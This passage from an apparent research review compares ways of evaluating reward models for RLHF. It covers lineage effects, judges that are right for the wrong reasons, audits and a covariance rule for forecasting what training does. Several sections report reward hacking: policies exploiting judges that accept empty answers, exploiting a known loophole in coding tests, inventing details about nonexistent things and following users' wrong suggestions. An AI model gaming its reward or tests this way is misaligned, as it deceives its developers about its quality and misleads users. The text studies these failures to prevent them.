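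The results for PPO were different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy. That policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and training it with DPO on similar preference data raised the average to 60.3. PPO reached about the same average with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Low benchmark scores could identify poor reward models, but above a modest score, differences no longer predicted which reward model would train the policy best.

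Some reward models with high scores did much worse than this. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 8B but was fine-tuned differently. The best of them scored 72.8 on the benchmark, against 68.2 for the best reward model built on the Tulu policy's own starting point. In PPO, the Instruct-based reward models often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all, and a smaller KL penalty didn't close the gap. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO, though the model it was built on had a stronger effect.

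The reward model doesn't seem to have failed because it misjudged the starting policy's responses, since best-of-16 results, which used those responses, continued to track the benchmark. Three other explanations are possible, and each would need a different test. The reward model might have become unreliable as the policy changed. It might have given the policy's responses nearly equal scores, which Razin and colleagues showed can slow learning even when the ranking is perfect. The mismatch might also have disrupted a part of PPO other than the score, such as the value function.

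The experiment also lacks a second policy. To show that the pairing of reward model and policy is responsible, someone would have to train a policy from the Instruct lineage on the same reward models and find the order reversed. If the Instruct-based reward models did badly with that policy too, they would just be poor reward models for PPO, and a better fixed test might have detected the problem.

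### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. On three benchmarks, the accuracies of Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge, differed by less than one percentage point. Lai and colleagues then used each model as the judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

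They attribute this to RRM-32B often choosing the right response for a bad reason. In one example, someone says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic response because of its bullets gets the comparison right, but during training the policy can add bullets without becoming more sympathetic.

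Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write reference reasons for each comparison and to check whether a judge's reasons matched them. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct choices for which the judge's reasons didn't match the reference reasons.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B wrong reasons | RRM-32B wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
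| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last benchmark, from 2024, tests agreement with human preferences. Its developers examined how reward model metrics relate to the results of DPO training. Lai and colleagues observe that DPO uses a fixed set of responses, so that study couldn't show how a reward model performs when a policy's responses keep changing.

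Across seven judges, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the trained policy's average result at only 0.22 to 0.38, with the lowest correlation for human preferences. When a choice counted as correct only if its reasons were also right, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This stricter score used the same comparisons and required no knowledge of the policy.

The apparently strong support for better tests over policy-specific ones rests on very few judges. Plain accuracy did poorly largely because of RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published averages give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score also gives at least one wrong prediction. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, without checking its reasons, lowered its stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1 per cent, but the policy trained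 with it did slightly better, averaging 59.4 instead of 59.1.

Lineage may matter here too. Like the policy, the six other judges were all Qwen3 models or versions of them, while other researchers had developed RRM-32B separately. Because the experiment used only one policy, it can't distinguish a judge that reasons badly from one that is poorly matched to the policy. The method also can't be applied directly to a scalar reward model, which gives no reasons.

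### A benchmark for individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built it from 2,830 questions, each with two good answers, only one of which meets the needs the asker described. The best reward model was about 76 per cent accurate. The researchers report that the benchmark predicts results after optimisation better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences do. They tested this with six scalar reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct. The last two columns below give the average share of the user's needs that the policy's answers met, as judged by a larger language model. The policy averaged about 0.136 before optimisation.

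| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and the result is 0.37 after PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16. The correlations for the older benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six reward models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from about a thousand comparisons per subject. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models.

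The least accurate reward model ranked second on results after PPO training, almost level with the most accurate. This may be because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the benchmark's answers. A reward model might fail to distinguish two polished answers but still recognise the better of two clumsy ones from a much smaller policy. Without this reward model, the correlation for the remaining five is 0.9. In this experiment, as in the one with RRM-32B, accuracy predicted the ranking of most reward models reasonably well but was badly wrong about one. A developer who trains on a single reward model therefore can't rely on the overall pattern holding for that model.

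Best-of-16 with the policy itself predicted the PPO results much better. It ranked the six reward models in the same order as PPO did, except that the fourth and fifth were swapped, for a correlation of 0.94. Best-of-$n$ takes far less compute than PPO, so it would be a convenient way to test a reward model for a given policy. However, it would have missed the lineage effect in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, where reward models that chose well among a policy's responses still failed to train it.

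### Are better test sets enough?

A defender of fixed tests can say that these failures come from crude tests, and that the remedy is to include more kinds of response and report the results for each. Let M be the reward model from the earlier example, with an accuracy of 90 per cent on terse pairs and 60 per cent on long-winded ones, and suppose that another, N, manages 75 per cent on both. On a test set with equal numbers of each, both reward models score 75 per cent. If we write $A_k$ for the accuracy on pairs of kind $k$ and $p_k$ for the share of a policy's pairs that are of that kind, the accuracy for the policy is

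$$A(\pi)=\sum_k p_k A_k.$$

If 80 per cent of a policy's pairs are terse, M's accuracy is 84 per cent and N's is 75 per cent. If only 20 per cent are terse, M's accuracy falls to 66 per cent and N's stays at 75 per cent. Which reward model is better depends on the policy, but each $A_k$ is a property of the reward model, so one laboratory can measure it and publish it for everyone. Users only have to find out how often their own policy produces each kind of pair, which requires no preference labels.

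A ranking may change with the policy only because different policies require a reward model to be accurate about different things, so the change doesn't show that scores lack a fixed meaning. The results by subject from Wen and colleagues fit this explanation for best-of-$n$. Accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with success on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34 at most with that success. Under PPO, however, the correlation between mathematical accuracy and success on mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on all the prompts at once lets changes on one kind affect the others.

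Training creates two further difficulties for this defence. The policy may start to write kinds of response that the test set lacks, so there is no $A_k$ for them. Within each kind, the policy will also shift towards responses that the reward model overrates, which lowers $A_k$. A test set would have to anticipate both changes. Adversarial searches can find some overrated responses in advance, but the SEAM experiments suggest that the policy will never write many of them.

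Better fixed tests therefore work well for best-of-$n$ and for ruling out weak reward models. For reinforcement learning, nobody has yet shown whether they can identify the best reward model across lineages. Showing that they can't would require a grid like the one by Lu and colleagues, with policies and reward models from several lineages.

### What a test that names its policy would report

A test for a particular policy doesn't have to be a full training run. A developer could run a short trial, save the policy at several points, and collect human comparisons of its responses at each one. Other candidate reward models could score the same pairs without new labels, although the pairs would reflect the reward model used in the trial. About 400 comparisons per point would measure an accuracy near 75 per cent to within about 4 percentage points. A useful report would include:

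1. The starting policy and the reference policy, the base model behind the reward model, and the source of the prompts. The lineage effect makes these part of the result.
2. The optimisation method, and the value of $\beta$ relative to the scale of the scores.
3. Accuracy on the policy's own responses at the start and at each later point, with the KL divergence reached. A steady fall would warn of overoptimisation while the average score was still rising.
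4. Accuracy on a standard fixed test, so that readers could tell a reward model that is poor in general from one that suits this policy badly.
5. How widely the scores of the policy's responses to each prompt are spread, as a sign of whether it can learn from them.
6. The change in quality over several runs, alongside runs with a second reward model. The judges should work from different instructions from those given to the people who labelled the training data, or they may approve of the same mistakes.

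A public leaderboard couldn't do this for every user's policy, but it could do it for a few standard policies from different lineages and publish the results for every pairing of reward model and policy. Until then, Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a successful reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of taking the top model from the leaderboard. Their result suggests starting the reward model from the same model as the policy.

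Even a policy-specific result covers only the part of training that the trial reached. If the reward model's accuracy was still 80 per cent when the trial stopped at a KL divergence of 10, the developer has little evidence about its accuracy at 50, and would need to collect new comparisons as training continues towards that point.

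## Whether the effect of a score can be predicted before training

Suppose a policy writes too many bulleted lists, and its developers retrain the reward model so that lists score lower. They want to predict how the policy will change before paying for another training run. Comparing the old and new scores would be enough if a score's effect depended only on the reward model, but if it also depends on the policy, they need samples of the policy's writing and perhaps records of earlier training runs.

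### Prices and rent

Two linked studies from 2026 borrow terms from economics for this problem. The price of a feature is the average fall in a response's score when someone deletes the feature and leaves the rest of the text alone. If $y^{-k}$ is response $y$ without feature $k$, the price is

$$p_k=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y^{-k})\big].$$

Rent is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, both measured in standard deviations on a common scale. The name comes from economics, where rent is income that a firm gets from favourable rules without producing more value.

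How much a feature raises or lowers a response's score seems to depend only on the reward model, and researchers can measure it without training a policy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly isolates one feature at a time and reports that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

But the amount a feature adds to the score also depends on the responses used to measure it. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted formatting from 18,537 responses that contained lists as well as headers or bold type. Deleting the headers and bold type lowered the average score by 0.174 standard deviations, deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. A response with either kind of formatting keeps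 most of the reward, so the amount one kind adds depends on whether the other is present. In one of their retrained reward models, the amount list markers add fell by 0.94 on responses from a policy that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, but by only 0.20 on responses from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### What policies learned under two reward models

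In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies built on Qwen and Llama against reward models built on each. The two reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons and had the same accuracy, 79.8 per cent. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward was rent, and the gold reward had levelled off without collapsing.

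The researchers then asked each policy about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and asked it 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
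| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Two equally accurate reward models produced opposite habits, and each produced the same habit in both policies trained on it. This is good evidence that some of a score's effect comes from the reward model, regardless of the policy.

It is less clear that anyone could have predicted these habits from the scores. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, which fits what happened. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally in the Qwen policy's responses, but scored invented details 0.56 higher in the Llama policy's responses. Yet training on the Llama reward model made the Llama policy invent details much less often. The policy probably moved to a third kind of response, such as explaining how to look the answer up, which no one could have predicted by comparing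 the scores for invented details and honest uncertainty.

A large rent doesn't guarantee exploitation either. Responses that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion got about the same proxy reward as those that didn't, though their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training barely changed how likely the policies were to agree, because agreeing didn't earn noticeably more proxy reward.

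### Training data, shared families and audits

Wang and colleagues call the share of a gain in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't match the capture index. In best-of-64 selection, it averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. At each size, the averages for the three policy families tested were similar, so a developer could estimate this effect without knowing much about the policy. After reinforcement learning, though, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the Llama policy's weaker start, which they think left it less real quality to gain.

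Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimisation didn't increase this bias. When policies had moved equally far from their starting points, the capture index differed by 0.002 between same-family and cross-family pairings, with an uncertainty of about ±0.1. This is compatible with the lineage effect Malik and colleagues found, because they measured how much the policy improved, whereas the capture index measures how much of a gain in score was real.

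The study also tested audits, in which a random share of responses was scored with the gold reward instead of the proxy. An audited response incurred a fine proportional to any rent above a tolerance. The study held the product of the audit probability and the fine rate constant. Language models judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's.

| Share audited | Fine rate | Win rate |
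|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, even though the expected fine for each response was the same. More frequent audits also bring more of the gold reward into training, but auditing 5 per cent of responses without a fine gave only 68.0 per cent. Rare large fines produced a few extreme training signals that dominated the updates. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing the spread of a response's reward as well as its average.

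Rare severe audits also cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20 but barely improved the win rate, so a developer who tracked only rent would have thought the audits were a success.

### The covariance rule

In the example with four responses, the covariance between score and true value determined whether quality rose. The forecasting study applies the same reasoning to any feature of a response. Let $f(y)$ be the amount of the feature in response $y$, such as the number of headers. A small training step of size $\eta$ raises or lowers each response's probability by a percentage proportional to its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score for that prompt. The average amount of the feature therefore changes by

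$$\Delta\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\;\approx\;\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_\pi(f,r),$$

whether or not the feature causes the higher score.

Now suppose developers replace $r_{\text{old}}$ with $r_{\text{new}}$, and write $\Delta r$ for the difference. The step changes the feature by $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(f,r_{\text{new}})$ where it would have changed it by $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(f,r_{\text{old}})$, so the edit accounts for $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(f,\Delta r)$. Averaged over prompts and accumulated over many steps, the effect of the edit is

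$$\Delta s\;\approx\;\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big].$$

Early in training, $\kappa$ is about $\eta$ times the number of steps. If training reaches the optimum under the KL penalty, $\kappa$ is $1/\beta$. $\Delta r$ comes from the two reward models, but the covariance has to be computed over responses the policy writes.

Biologists call this relationship the Price equation, after George Price. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact version for language models and give an example. They rewarded a small model only for correct answers to arithmetic questions, but each prompt also contained another person's suggested answer. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The exact version uses each response's probability both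 before and after the update, so it can explain a change but not predict it.

### One edit with opposite effects on two policies

Suppose two policies each write long responses half the time and use lists half the time. Policy A uses lists mostly in long responses, and policy B uses them mostly in short ones. Each policy is optimal for the reward model's original scores at $\beta=1$. Developers then edit the reward model to subtract 1 point from every long response.

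| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a list | 40% | 10% |
| Long, without a list | 10% | 40% |
| Short, with a list | 10% | 40% |
| Short, without a list | 40% | 10% |
| Covariance of lists with the score change | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Share with lists before the edit | 50% | 50% |
| Forecast share after the edit | 35% | 65% |
| Actual share at the new optimum | 36% | 64% |

For policy A, the covariance is the average of the product, −0.4, minus the product of the averages, $0.5\times(-0.5)$. The last row comes from multiplying the probability of every long response by $e^{-1}$ and rescaling.

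The edit makes lists less common in policy A's responses and more common in policy B's, although it has nothing to do with lists. Removing the list markers from a long response leaves it long, so the edit doesn't change how much the markers affect the score. A forecast based on that effect would have predicted no change in how often either policy uses lists.

### The forecasting experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the covariance rule on controlled edits to a reward model. They started from six parent policies with 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their training seeds. They then retrained the reward model in eight versions, each with a different combination of higher and lower rewards for four features: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. To change the reward for a feature, they added pairs of responses, one with the feature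 and the same one without it, and shifted the labels to make the predicted preference stronger or weaker. They trained a ninth version, a placebo, on the same pairs with unshifted labels.

The researchers trained each parent with each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before the first run, they had every parent generate 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored the responses with all nine reward models, and finalized their forecasts.

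With two of the edited reward models, responses grew so long that many reached the length limit, 30 per cent with one model and 48 per cent with the other. A rule set in advance excluded these two models from the main analysis. That left 24 effects, one for each combination of six edits and four features. For 20 of them, the forecast had the same direction for all six parents, and all 20 forecast directions were right at the end of training.

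A second forecast used only how much each feature's weight in the score changed and how often the weighted features occurred together. It also predicted the direction correctly in all 20 cases, but it predicted the size of the changes less accurately than the covariance rule did.

| Share of the change explained, steps 160–200 | Covariance rule | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold type | 71% | 87% |
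| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The change in score from removing one feature predicted the effect of training well for formatting but failed for length, because length can't be removed from a response while everything else stays the same. The edited reward models also changed the scores of longer responses, and the covariance rule accounts for every change in score, even if nobody has identified the feature responsible.

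The 82 per cent is partly a fit, because the researchers chose $\kappa$ for each feature to match the results. The fitted values were between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that the optimum at $\beta=0.005$ implies, so the theory alone would have greatly overestimated the changes. In a stricter test, the researchers applied the same values to three ordinary upgrades, in which a reward model trained on more comparisons replaced the original. The rule then explained 66 per cent of the change. It also held under GRPO, a training algorithm that divides each advantage by the spread of scores for the prompt. There it explained 75 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for prices.

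These results show that a good deal about formatting and length can be predicted from the policy's samples and two sets of scores. A program can easily count such features, but the rule would be harder to test on something like evasiveness. The six parents were also nearly interchangeable, since the change in how much headers and lists affected the score varied by at most 0.04 between them, so the experiment couldn't show whether one edit has opposite effects on different policies.

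### Starting policies that differ by design

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, deliberately varied the starting policy. Their rewards came from language models that judged whether an answer to a mathematics problem matched a reference. Some of these judges accepted answers with no content, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers made three starting policies by planting 14 such patterns in the fine-tuning data at different rates and rotating the rates among the patterns. They then trained each policy against the same judges.

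A policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often was exploited first in 2. The pattern with the highest product of these two rates was exploited first in all 12. If a policy writes a pattern in 1 per cent of its responses and the judge accepts it half the time, a training step with 256 responses contains about 1.3 rewarded examples on average.

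This is close to the covariance rule. If a policy writes a pattern with probability $p$, and the judge accepts responses containing it with probability $a$ and a share $q$ of all the policy's responses, then the covariance between writing the pattern and being accepted is $p(a-q)$. A version adjusted for the spread of rewards separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than the simple product did.

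The experiment shows that inspecting a judge can reveal its flaws without showing which one a particular policy will exploit. The experiment's main weakness is that the patterns were planted. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy contained any of them, and policies without planted patterns exploited none within 300 steps.

### How long a forecast lasts

The covariance rule applies to any quantity that can be calculated for a response, including rent. Over steps 20 to 30, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual effects of the six edits on rent was 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 it was −0.77, so the edits forecast to reduce rent most tended to increase it most.

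The ranking observed early in training also reversed later, so a 30-step trial would have misled developers about as badly as the forecast did. Early differences from the placebo were at most 0.03 standard deviations, while the largest late difference was 0.23. The gold reward came from other reward models, so people might not have seen the same reversal.

Such reversals can happen because the covariance is an average over the policy's responses, and training changes those responses. In the example with four responses, a forecast from the reference policy would correctly predict the initial rise in quality but couldn't predict the later fall.

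The formula $p(a-q)$ implies the same for the planted patterns. When a policy begins to exploit one pattern, the judge accepts more of its responses and $q$ rises. Other patterns then gain only if their acceptance rates are above the new $q$. In several runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later overtook the first one, which could not have been included in a forecast from the starting policy.

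Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance after 400 steps in a separate set of runs, where one edit had lowered the reward for formatting. With $\beta=0.02$, the incentive to remove formatting was about twice as strong as at the start. With $\beta=0.005$, the incentive had reversed, and the edited reward model now favoured formatting relative to the placebo. These policies wrote responses 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo's, but the researchers don't know why the incentive reversed. This is the closest real case to policies A and B, because the same edit gave opposite incentives to policies that started from the same parents.

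The paper tentatively attributes the late rise in rent to how far the policy has moved. Rent rose most in the runs with the most extra KL divergence, and policies moved furthest when the edit had lowered the price of headers. But this pattern was found only after the results were in, and in a later test the gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance increased.

Rent fell as forecast with each of the three ordinary upgrades, and their order at step 200 also matched the forecast. None of them lowered the price of headers. The researchers also applied the rule to 13 earlier fixes, such as audits and length penalties, whose outcomes they already knew. The forecasts had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the ranking by rent, but only 0.28 to 0.51 with the ranking by gold reward. Developers care more about gold reward, since rent can fall without the responses improving.

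The researchers therefore recommend tracking the KL divergence during training and recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint. This updates the forecast for the policy at that checkpoint, but nobody can yet calculate from the starting policy how the covariance will change.

### Learning from earlier training runs

One way to predict further ahead is to learn from past training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when at least half of a policy's responses to coding problems would exploit a known loophole in the tests. The starting rate of exploitation wasn't enough to predict this, because some policies with a higher starting rate took longer to reach that point. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem also changed how long the same starting policy took.

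One simulator keeps, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. It learns from real runs how each batch of responses changes those probabilities, including for other problems. Trained on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical time of takeover for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5 per cent, because runs with identical settings varied so much.

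The simulator needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the loophole. The reward came from program-checked tests, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a learned reward model. Developers often discover such a model's weaknesses only after a policy has exploited them.
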